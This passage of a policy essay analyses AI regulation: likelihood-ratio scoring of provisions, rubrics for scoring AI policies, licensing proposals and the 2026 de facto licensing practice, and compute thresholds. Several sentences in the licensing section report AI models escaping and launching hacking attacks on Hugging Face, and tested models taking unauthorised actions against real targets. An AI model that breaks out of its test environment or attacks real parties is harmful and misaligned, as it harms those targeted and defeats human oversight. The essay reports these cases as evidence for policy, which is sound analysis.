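The replacement for a mechanism can be existing law, or no rule at all if nothing available would reduce the hazard. "Gather more evidence" is the easiest verdict to misuse. The present law stays in force during the research, so an analyst who chooses this verdict should say what to find out, who could do it and by when.

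### How much each piece of evidence should count

Suppose a bill requires every covered developer to employ a head of security with at least five years' experience at a frontier developer. Large developers support the requirement. An analyst then finds that the requirement is a dominated design, because a security chief from a bank could protect a model equally well for less money. How confident should we be that the provision protects incumbents more than the hazard requires?

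A *likelihood ratio* measures how much a piece of evidence should move us. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, because we would be just as likely to see it either way. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, put the rule for using it into words:

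**Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

We call a provision "protective" if it protects incumbents more than the hazard reduction requires. This example uses invented numbers. Before we consider the evidence, the prior odds that a provision is protective are 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. If incumbents support 80% of protective provisions and 40% of other provisions, their support has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.4, or 2. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

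Now suppose analysts find a dominated design in 60% of protective provisions and 10% of the others. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.1, or 6, so finding one raises the odds that the provision is protective to 12 to 1, or 92%. The finding would nearly settle the matter if it were certain to be correct, but analysts miss some alternatives and misjudge the cost or effect of others.

It may be easier to picture 200 provisions, half of them protective:

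| | Protective | Not protective | Share protective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All provisions | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Incumbents support the provision | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| Incumbents support it, and an analyst independently finds it dominated | 48 | 4 | 92% |
| The same, but knowing about the support influenced the analyst | 48 | 8 | 86% |

In the last row, the two pieces of evidence aren't independent. An analyst who already knows that large developers like a provision may look harder for something wrong with it. If that suspicion doubles the mistaken findings from four to eight while the correct ones stay at 48, the likelihood ratio for the finding falls from 6 to 3 and the probability falls to 86%. If the analyst condemned everything that incumbents supported, the finding would add nothing and the probability would return to 67%. Mortera and Dawid's rule is to assess evidence that arrives partway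 through a case in light of what came before.

This problem is worse when a company repeats itself. It might support a provision in a letter, a blog post and testimony to Congress. Counting these as three separate pieces of evidence would give odds of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, which is 89%. But all three express one decision, so the right figure is still close to 67%.

Evidence can also lower the probability that a provision is protective. If incumbents publicly oppose 20% of protective provisions and 60% of others, their opposition has a likelihood ratio of one third, which lowers a 50% probability to 25%.

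The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who initially thought that only one provision in ten was protective would reach 57% on the same independent evidence that took us from 50% to 92%. Mortera and Dawid write that courts often ask forensic experts to report only the likelihood ratio, because jurors can reasonably start from different odds. An analyst could do the same and let readers supply their own starting probability.

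The biggest weakness of this method is that nobody has measured these ratios for AI rules. To measure them, a researcher would need to take a large set of older provisions whose effects on incumbents are known and count how many of those provisions incumbents had supported. Until then, ranges are better than single figures. If the ratio is between 1.2 and 3 for support and between 2 and 10 for the dominance finding, even odds become a probability between 71% and 97%.

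The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* says that likelihood ratios are now a common measure of the relevance of trial evidence, but the use of probability in legal judgement has had critics since the legal scholar Laurence Tribe attacked it in 1971. Tribe worried that jurors would give too much weight to quantifiable factors. An analyst of AI rules faces the same temptation, since a start-up's legal bill is much easier to count than the attacks a rule would prevent. Writing the ratios down still seems worthwhile, because a critic can dispute a claim that support is twice as likely for a protective provision more easily than a claim that support is "telling".

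### A scoring form

Here is a form for the head-of-security provision, again with invented figures.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the provision require? | A head of security with five years' experience at a frontier developer |
| What is the hazard? | A criminal group steals a model, removes its refusals and uses it to release a pathogen that kills more than 50 people |
| How much does the provision reduce the hazard? | 5% to 15% |
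| Which link is weakest? | Managers may ignore the head of security's advice |
| What is the best alternative? | The same job, open to anyone with five years' experience of protecting valuable secrets in any industry |
| How much would the alternative reduce the hazard? | 5% to 15% |
| What does it cost a start-up with $20 million in revenue? | $1.5 million a year (7.5% of revenue), or $0.5 million (2.5%) under the alternative |
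| What does it cost an incumbent? | Almost nothing extra, because it already employs such a person |
| Does it protect incumbents more than the hazard requires? | Probably (86%) |
| Why does it exist? | Unknown. Two large developers support it, but no record shows who proposed it |
| **Verdict** | **Replace the mechanism** |
| What would change the verdict? | A test in which hired attackers steal more from firms whose head of security came from another industry |

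The verdict doesn't depend much on the 86% probability. On these figures, widening the requirement wouldn't reduce safety, so it would be sensible even if the probability were 40%. The probability matters more when a change that helps entrants would also make the rule less effective at reducing the hazard.

An analyst who looked only for favouritism would miss a second amendment, which would address the weakest link. If managers can ignore the head of security, lawmakers could require them to record their reasons in writing when they do. This duty would apply to both large and small firms, and would probably improve safety more than any change to the job requirements.

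If the analyst lacks the information to answer a question, they should say so rather than enter a zero. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in its system for scoring countries' AI policies from 1 to 5. A policy gets a 1 on a criterion only if a defined search of the official documents finds nothing about that criterion. If the documents are unavailable or nobody can translate them reliably, the criterion is "not scorable" and is left out of the average.

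### Common errors

If a criticism of a provision would read the same had the provision said something else, that is a sign that the critic is **judging a rule by its author**. For example, an argument against the head-of-security clause based on a large developer's support for it would work equally well against a ban on storing passwords in plain text. Critics can avoid this mistake by rating the provision before finding out who wrote it.

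A related error is to treat any benefit to incumbents as proof of intent, usually in phrases like "designed to crush start-ups" that rest only on a cost estimate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that capture can happen without corruption, even though it strongly criticises central AI regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* likewise notes that Stigler's theory doesn't make all regulation "futile or malign". An analyst who has only a cost estimate should report the benefit but make no claim about intent until the drafting record comes closer to Carpenter's standard.

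People also **forget that having no rule can serve incumbents**. They judge a bill's burden on start-ups as if start-ups and incumbents competed on equal terms today. But a hospital that can't check whether a start-up's model is safe may buy from a company it has heard of, and a credible outside check could help the start-up win that sale. Large technology companies have also often turned existing regulation to their own advantage, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Filling in the same form for "no new rule", including the line on what it does for incumbents, corrects this mistake.

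**Judging a whole bill at once** is harder to notice, because the analyst may believe they have scored each provision separately. The *halo effect* is the tendency to let one overall impression influence every rating. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) treats very high consistency across unrelated qualities as a warning sign of it. If someone rates a bill's incident reporting, penalties and preemption clause all at 8 out of 10, the scores may reflect their opinion of the bill's sponsor. One remedy is to score one kind of provision across several bills before moving on to the next.

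The last error is demanding proof from one side only. A critic may want trial results before accepting that an audit prevents harm, yet assert without evidence that the audit will drive start-ups abroad. Supporters make the same error when they require a company to prove its model safe but offer no proof that the required test detects danger. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank sceptical of regulation, complains in *Rules for Robots* that AI proposals tend to lack an empirical basis and may put the United States at a competitive disadvantage. The complaint about evidence is often fair, but the prediction about competition also needs evidence.

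Lawmakers must decide who bears the burden of proof in the rule itself. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) proposes mechanisms that make AI providers supply statistical evidence of compliance, and warns that these may raise the cost of entry and strengthen well-resourced incumbents. Analysts assessing the rule, however, should hold both sides to the same standard. They can do this by asking each side to give its estimate as a range and to name an observation that would change its mind.

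### Published scoring instruments

Several groups have built tools for scoring AI policies. These tools mostly measure what a policy's text contains, which is easier than judging whether the policy would work.

Carvão and colleagues developed their rubric from 91 policies and interviews with 24 experts. Their software splits each policy into 200-word passages and measures how close each passage is in meaning to 31 rubric lines, such as testing requirements and whistleblower protections. The closest passage sets the score for each line. In 73 of the 91 policies, the highest-scoring category matched the one the researchers had assigned. This was a fairly easy test, because the same policies had helped shape the rubric.

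The score measures whether a subject comes up, and the researchers warn that it doesn't distinguish between promoting something, restricting it and exempting firms from it. A bill that banned outside audits could therefore score about as well as one that required them.

Carvão and colleagues also gave the rubric to six commercial language models. The models' safety scores for California's SB 53 ranged from 50 to 78.75 out of 100. The researchers' own software scored the law twice, once among the industrial policies and once among the safety policies, and gave it safety scores of 43.87 and 55.28. The two entries may be based on different parts of the law, which also deals with public computing resources.

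Five of the six models gave SB 53 a zero in the antitrust category, which includes barriers to entry. The zeros suggest that the law contains little about market power, but they don't measure what the law costs an entrant, so they don't show whether it protects incumbents.

Brown University (2026) describes a more modest instrument, AISLE, in which trained students answer 159 questions about what a bill contains. The team deliberately avoids saying which bills are good. CNTR (2026), the Brown centre that runs the project, reports that students scored 136 bills between January and May 2026, with at least one graduate student and two undergraduates reading each. CNTR's *Understanding AI Legislation* (2025) had acknowledged that bias or inconsistent scoring could affect the results of an earlier version. Having at least three readers for each bill should help, but CNTR (2026) gives no figure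 for how often they agreed.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. These frameworks are company policies, but they matter here because laws such as SB 53 rely on them. The scores reflect whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores so that outsiders can challenge any they think are wrong. Publishing this evidence is good practice for any scoring form.

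Advocacy groups build their policy positions into the tools they publish for evaluating bills. In *AI Legislation Scorecard*, written for the privacy group EPIC, Williams (2024) wants bills to let individuals sue and to avoid preempting more protective state laws. The FRONTIER Act would fall short on preemption no matter how much it reduced the risk of a biological attack. Americans for Prosperity's *Evaluating AI Policy Proposals* starts from the opposite concern, that heavy-handed rules stifle innovation. Either tool can help someone who shares the group's aims, but a high score mostly shows that a bill matches the group's positions.

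Prabhakar and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown their rubric to be reliable and that several evaluators still need to test it. Results from similar tasks suggest this caution is justified. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six legal experts judged whether technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act, with three experts reading each excerpt. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is just below the minimums that *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes for AI evaluations, which are 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.70 for scoring safety or risk. Two of the experts leaned in opposite directions, and excluding them raised alpha to 0.786.

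A single agreement figure can also be misleading. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated how ready various methods of governing AI models in use were, and a second person re-rated seven of them. Their ratings matched on five methods and differed by one point on the other two. The agreement score was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it, but neither figure is very informative with only seven items.

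Even large disagreements about scores may not change a verdict. *ChildAI-Gov* (2026) scored 57 education-technology policies twice, once by keyword search and once with a language model. The two scores were within one point only 52% of the time. On transparency, the keyword method gave an average of 6.1 and the language model gave 3.3, because policies often used the right words without explaining anything in a way a child could follow. Yet changing the scoring method altered the overall verdict on just one policy, because separate checks for risk and manipulative design largely decided the verdicts. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, and the tool has had no outside validation.

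Two people should therefore complete the form separately and compare both their numbers and their verdicts. They should also keep their original answers. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* couldn't report how well its raters agreed because nobody had saved their individual scores.

AI models can help decide which provisions need more readers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts classifying texts agreed with each other 93% of the time when language models largely agreed, but only 60% of the time when the models were divided. An analyst with a 100-page bill could first have several models classify its provisions, then send the ones the models disagree about to a third or fourth person.

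## Applying the tests to licensing

A licence is the most restrictive rule that legislators have proposed for AI, because an activity stays illegal until an official approves it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) contrasts licensing with registration, in which a firm files some information and carries on without waiting for approval. But a rule called registration can work like a licence. The United States, for example, "registers" a pesticide only after officials have weighed its costs and benefits.

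### What needs permission

A *developer licence* lets a firm build or sell AI models in general, much as a medical licence lets a doctor practise. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed one for dominant technology platforms, including those that offer generative AI, and measured dominance by users and sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a licensing rule based on market power can fail to cover the firm with the most important new model.

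A *model licence* covers one model, as a drug approval covers one drug. Officials can require it before release or before training. Only a licence required before training deals with a model that thieves steal from the developer, or that the developer uses only in-house.

A firm faces a *de facto licence* when no law requires it to ask permission but it expects trouble if it doesn't. An analyst can find evidence of this kind of licence in what happened to firms that released a model without asking, or that asked and had to wait, but not in the text of a rule.

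### When prior permission fits the hazard

Officials have less need to examine every model beforehand if they can withdraw a dangerous one quickly, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would allow. Requiring prior permission fits best when withdrawal would come too late. Open-weight models are the clearest case because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

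A rough condition for requiring permission is:

**Chance that a model is dangerous × share of dangerous models the review stops × harm before anyone could stop it > cost of the review**

Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in 100 is dangerous and does $1 billion of damage each week, and that a licensing review costs society $50 million per model, including the cost of delay and of wrongly blocking safe models. If officials could withdraw a dangerous model within two weeks, the expected harm before withdrawal would be $20 million per model, so even a perfect review wouldn't be worth its cost. If the weights were public and the damage went on for a year, the expected harm would be $520 million. A review that caught only half of the dangerous models would then prevent $260 million of expected harm, which is more than it costs.

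The review also needs a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones. Suppose developers submit 100 models, five of which are dangerous, and the test fails four of those five but also 19 of the 95 safe ones. Officials would block 23 models, only four of which would be dangerous. Start-ups with a single product would be hurt most by the 19 mistaken blocks.

Whoever runs the test needs enough skill to produce a result others can trust, the power to refuse permission, and a deadline. Without a deadline, an understaffed office could effectively ban a model by never testing it.

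### What has changed since 2024

Guha and colleagues doubted that the American government could meet these conditions. Car regulators can design crash tests because they know how people use cars, but a general-purpose model has no single task, and its developer may not know all its uses when building it. Developers also update their models often, so a regulator has to decide which updates need a new licence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, and was exploring ways to approve some planned changes in advance. But those devices have narrow uses, and the FDA took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application in 2018.

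The doubts about whether models add much danger are now the most outdated. Guha and colleagues compared a chatbot's advice on starting a pandemic with Wikipedia and found that Wikipedia gave similar pointers. It would be hard to claim now that models add so little to hacking. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's escaped models attacked, counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

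Defining a standard has become somewhat easier because a government can test for one dangerous ability and ignore a model's other uses, but interpreting the results is still hard. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in July by two models it was testing, and its researchers still don't fully understand why the models went after real targets instead of the test environment.

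Evasion, another of the 2024 worries, has probably become a bigger problem. Nolan describes open-weight models from Chinese companies as "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier. An American licence can't stop a foreign company from publishing weights, though it could restrict who offers the model commercially in the United States.

### How American aviation separated entry from safety

For two decades, American airlines needed permission from two agencies. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which Stigler had used as an example, controlled entry, routes and fares. An applicant had to show that the "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing airlines could object. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications to start a scheduled domestic airline and granted none. Congress later abolished it. From 1958, the other agency, now the Federal Aviation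 Administration (FAA), certified that aircraft, crews and airlines were safe.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The FAA's certificates remained, as did a lighter check, now run by the Department of Transportation, on whether a new airline has competent managers and enough money.

The number of airlines with federal certificates for scheduled service rose from roughly 40 in 1978 to roughly 100 by the mid-1980s, although some of the newly certified airlines had already been flying charters or routes within one state. Most of the new airlines later failed or merged. Abolishing the entry licence let newcomers in but did not permanently reduce the largest carriers' share of the market. The eight largest had about 80% of domestic traffic in 1978 and more than 90% by the early 1990s.

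Airline accidents did not become more common after deregulation. The economist Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) in 1977 and 1978 and had pushed for deregulation, later wrote that accident rates from 1979 to 1990 were 20% to 45% below their average in the six or twelve years before, depending on the measure. He added that low fares had saved lives by drawing people out of cars, which are more dangerous.

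Kahn's comparison doesn't prove that deregulation made flying safer. Accident rates had been falling since the 1950s as airlines switched to jets and adopted better instruments, and they might have fallen faster under the old system. Nancy Rose studied 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, particularly among smaller carriers. If competition cuts profits, it could make flying somewhat less safe.

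Researchers also disagreed about whether new airlines were less safe than established ones. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler found in 1989 that they were not. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people, a congressional watchdog reported that new airlines had more safety problems on average in their early years. Even if the watchdog was right, the FAA could inspect new airlines more closely and still let them fly. The CAB's entry licence looks like a dominated design as a safety measure, because abolishing it removed a large burden on entrants with no visible loss of safety.

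Safety licences can fail too. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. This failure is closer to regulatory capture that weakens safety checks than to a barrier that keeps competitors out.

AI licensing should separate the two kinds of permission. Officials can reasonably ask whether a model gives novices dangerous help, but they shouldn't ask whether the country needs another AI developer. The comparison doesn't show that an AI safety licence would work as well as the FAA's, which rests on decades of crash investigations and a good understanding of why wings and engines fail.

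### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Brookings, a Washington think tank, replied that a licence is inherently a "vehicle for incumbent enrichment". That claim is too broad, because it fits the Civil Aeronautics Board but mostly doesn't fit the Federal Aviation Administration. Altman's proposal combined a safety duty with a licence to operate, but he didn't specify a test, so nobody could judge how well the proposal would fit the hazard.

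Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing body the same year. Their September bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, takes a less direct approach to licensing. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and forbid developers to release such a system unless they take part. The department would then have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system, which could include licences. A longer draft from Senator Blackburn's office has sections with the same headings, though this doesn't show that one text copied the other.

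Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a different plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. He proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The AI industry would provide most of its funding. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

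Fortune (2026) reported that the heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies endorsed the idea. Three days after the essay appeared, the White House was reportedly reviewing a proposal based on the same model, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations.

Hassabis's trigger is a set of capability benchmarks, which track the hazard more closely than company size does. It would cover open and closed models from any country and exempt everything below the frontier. He would also, rightly, delay compulsion until the test worked. The main risk for entrants is that the leading developers, who would advise on the tests at first, could favour ones that suit their own models. Hassabis wants the body to write its own secret tests eventually and to have independent experts and open-source representatives on its board, both of which would help. His claim that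 a "Frontier Lab" designation would carry "significant prestige" is less reassuring, because customers might read a safety designation as a mark of quality.

### Permission in practice, June to August 2026

The Trump administration had promised not to license AI. In the spring, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to the online law and policy journal Just Security. In May, Trump pulled a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China.

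The president signed a revised order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

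On 12 June, ten days after the order and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter requiring it to get an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, links the letter partly to a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users and restored them on 1 July.

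The legal basis was shaky. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries but applied to all foreign nationals, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The export rules normally treat handing over technology as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable never receives the model's weights. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised this objection.

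Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and said that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

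After the first case, Lee had wondered whether the government was singling Anthropic out or had a new policy for the whole industry. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded from the GPT-5.6 case that the policy was industry-wide. Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress article that no single step creates a licensing regime but that together the steps amount to one. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, Conner (2026) again calls the system de facto licensing and asks which models it covers and who can see its rules.

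"De facto licence" seems a fair description. OpenAI asked for approval, waited and got it, and the withdrawal of a rival's models had shown what could happen otherwise. Nobody has publicly tested the other half of the claim by refusing a request and releasing a model anyway.

### Testing the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The bill defines its hazard too broadly. Its "adverse AI incidents" include loss of control and use of AI as a weapon, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The Department of Energy's testers can measure whether a model finds security flaws, but they have no comparable test for how it will affect wages.

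The bill triggers a test, but the result doesn't appear to lead to any step that would avoid harm. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban on deployment until a model meets the bill's "required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria. A developer must take part in the programme and hand over materials on request, including code, training data and weights. It then receives a report on the risks. If the report found that the model could help a novice grow a pathogen, the developer could apparently still release it.

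The developer might fix the model voluntarily, and the report would give other officials a reason to act. So the duty has some value, but less than the word "prohibition" suggests. A warning without a power to refuse would fail if the developer planned to publish the weights, which is the case where prior permission fits best.

The bill does cover some dangers that arise before a model's release. A developer must take part in the programme once it takes steps to start a large training run, so the programme could examine a model that is still in-house. Requiring permission to release a model can't prevent earlier harm, such as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing.

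For entrants, the bill's most worrying omission is a deadline for the department. The department could keep asking for materials, and a developer that failed to supply them couldn't legally release its model. For a small firm, a long wait could cost more than complying with the bill. The bill also has no delayed start, though the department would get 90 days to set up the programme. Read literally, the bill would bar everyone from offering a covered model until then, because there would be no programme to take part in. This would harm incumbents most, so it looks like a drafting mistake.

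The fine is at least $1 million a day for any violator. Each day of violation would take about 18 days' revenue from a firm that makes $20 million a year, and less than half an hour's revenue from one that makes $20 billion. A judge could raise the fine for the larger firm but couldn't go below the minimum for the smaller one. However, the bill doesn't charge developers for the tests, which spares small firms what could be a large fixed cost.

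A better design would name one or two hazards, set a pass mark for each, and let the developer release the model if officials hadn't decided within 30 days. Unlike the bill, it would also let officials refuse a release, so it might burden some entrants more and isn't better in every respect. But the deadline alone would clearly help entrants, and it would reduce safety only slightly if the department had enough staff to meet it.

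### Testing the 2026 practice

The practice addresses a narrower hazard, mainly hacking, and has a benchmark aimed at it. Its coverage is harder to defend. Nolan reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though officials haven't clearly defined either condition. Nolan also reports that it appears to leave out open-weight models. A company can switch off a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall published weights. The framework therefore seems to omit the models for which prior review would be most useful, although The Daily Signal's sources say officials could add them later.

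The order may also miss models that a company keeps for itself, because it sets the period of government access by the planned release date. The America First Policy Institute wants developers to disclose any system, at any stage of development, that matches or exceeds their own state of the art as the order's benchmark defines it.

On 4 August officials briefed a few large companies on the finished framework and said they wouldn't publish it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that firms left out may not volunteer because they know too little about the process.

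This kind of secrecy probably favours firms with access to officials. A company that knows the criteria can schedule its tests and promise customers a launch date, while an outsider has to guess. Smaller developers told Nolan that customers might also come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Websites similarly favoured the largest vendors just after the GDPR took effect. Exempting open-weight developers from the review could therefore still hurt them.

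The evidence that Nvidia influenced the exemption is suggestive but limited. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff took part in the meetings, and that the company's chief executive, who advocates open models, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before. Carpenter's standard would require evidence that Nvidia asked for the exemption and that officials would otherwise have covered open models.

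Anthropic, an incumbent, was the first company to lose its models. This is weak evidence for or against the claim that the practice protects incumbents. Only a few established companies had models this capable, so almost any rule aimed at such models would have affected an incumbent first, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1.

The case does show that being an incumbent isn't enough protection. Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department in court since earlier in the year, and the Commerce Department's letter contained no public criteria that Anthropic could use to contest the decision. A system like this may favour companies on good terms with the administration, whatever their size. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was restricted for 12, but that difference can't settle the question because these are only two cases and the government may have found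 different problems. The first covered model from a company that wasn't at the August briefing would provide better evidence.

There is a good argument for keeping the government's hacking tests secret, since developers could train models to pass published tests and attackers could learn from them. But that doesn't justify hiding who is covered, who decides, how long a review takes or how to appeal. Officials could publish all of that and keep the test questions classified, which would be as safe as the present practice and easier on entrants.

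Congress would have to legislate the rest. A second Just Security article argues that the administration couldn't have lawfully created a mandatory licence without a new statute or some existing authority that the order doesn't invoke. A statute could replace the export letter with a power to halt a model for stated reasons, and require a judge to review the decision within days.

### Verdicts

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill mainly needs strengthening, and the 2026 practice mainly needs a different mechanism.

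| Provision | Verdict | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawley-Blumenthal bill** | | |
| Duty to take part in testing | Strengthen | Let officials refuse release of a model that fails a test for a named hazard |
| Ban on release by developers who don't take part | Replace the mechanism | Allow release if officials haven't decided within 30 days |
| List of adverse incidents | Narrow | Drop economic competition, labour markets and civil liberties |
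| Minimum fine of $1 million a day | Replace the mechanism | Set the minimum in proportion to revenue |
| **2026 practice** | | |
| Early government access to closed models | Keep | None |
| Unpublished framework | Replace the mechanism | Publish everything except the test questions |
| Export-control letters | Replace the mechanism | Use a statutory power with written reasons and quick court review |
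| Omission of open-weight models | Gather more evidence | Have the NSA download the best open models, run its benchmark on them and report within three months whether any would be covered |

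## Applying the tests to compute thresholds

A law that requires a licence, a safety framework or an audit must first define which developers it covers. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the FRONTIER Act and the laws of California and New York all start from 10^26 operations of training compute, and the European Union starts from 10^25. The threshold only determines how much of the hazard the law covers and how many harmless models it covers as well. Both amounts change every year as developers learn to get more capability from less compute.

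### Counting the operations

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, which is one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each, so:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

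Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 17 × 10^12, or 1.02 × 10^26, operations, just above the American threshold of 10^26. Training it on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the calculation.

The other method starts from the chips. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 96 days on 30,000 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million.

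A developer can do either calculation before training starts, but outsiders often can't because companies seldom publish the inputs. In those cases, the research group Epoch AI infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 8 × 10^25 could easily be above or below 10^26.

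The developer's own figure also depends on what compute the law counts. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists some of the unclear cases. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, a lab may try an experimental method that adds nothing, and a future model might keep learning after its release. If two states treated these cases differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one and not in the other.

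### The lines in law

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| **Extra test for the heavier duties** | None | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same as California | Revenue and AI spending |
| **Who can move the threshold** | The European Commission, up or down | The legislature | The legislature | An Under Secretary, up only |
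| **Can officials add a model below it?** | Yes | No | No | No |

In the EU, a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though its developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it used less compute but has equivalent capabilities. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more than a rebuttable presumption would suggest, because an office with few staff needs a definite cutoff. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

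California's statute, which CounselStack reproduces, counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Developers that meet only the compute test must produce a short report on each model. The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a California State Assembly analysis. By September the bill no longer included that power. Instead, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

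The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows that the state adopted California's revenue test. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A state office may recommend updates from 2028, but the text gives it no clear power to change the definitions itself.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that legislators first passed, had two features that the final law lacks. It set a threshold of $100 million in computing costs in addition to the threshold of 10^26 operations, so models would have dropped out of the law as computing became cheaper. It also covered models trained on a frontier model's outputs if training them cost more than $5 million.

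### Who is above the lines

Epoch AI identified 33 models that developers had probably trained with at least 10^25 operations. The 12 developers included the oil company Aramco and the chipmaker Nvidia as well as AI labs. Epoch's estimates put only two models above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). Epoch gave no numerical estimate for several others, and it couldn't rule out that another 22 models had passed 10^25.

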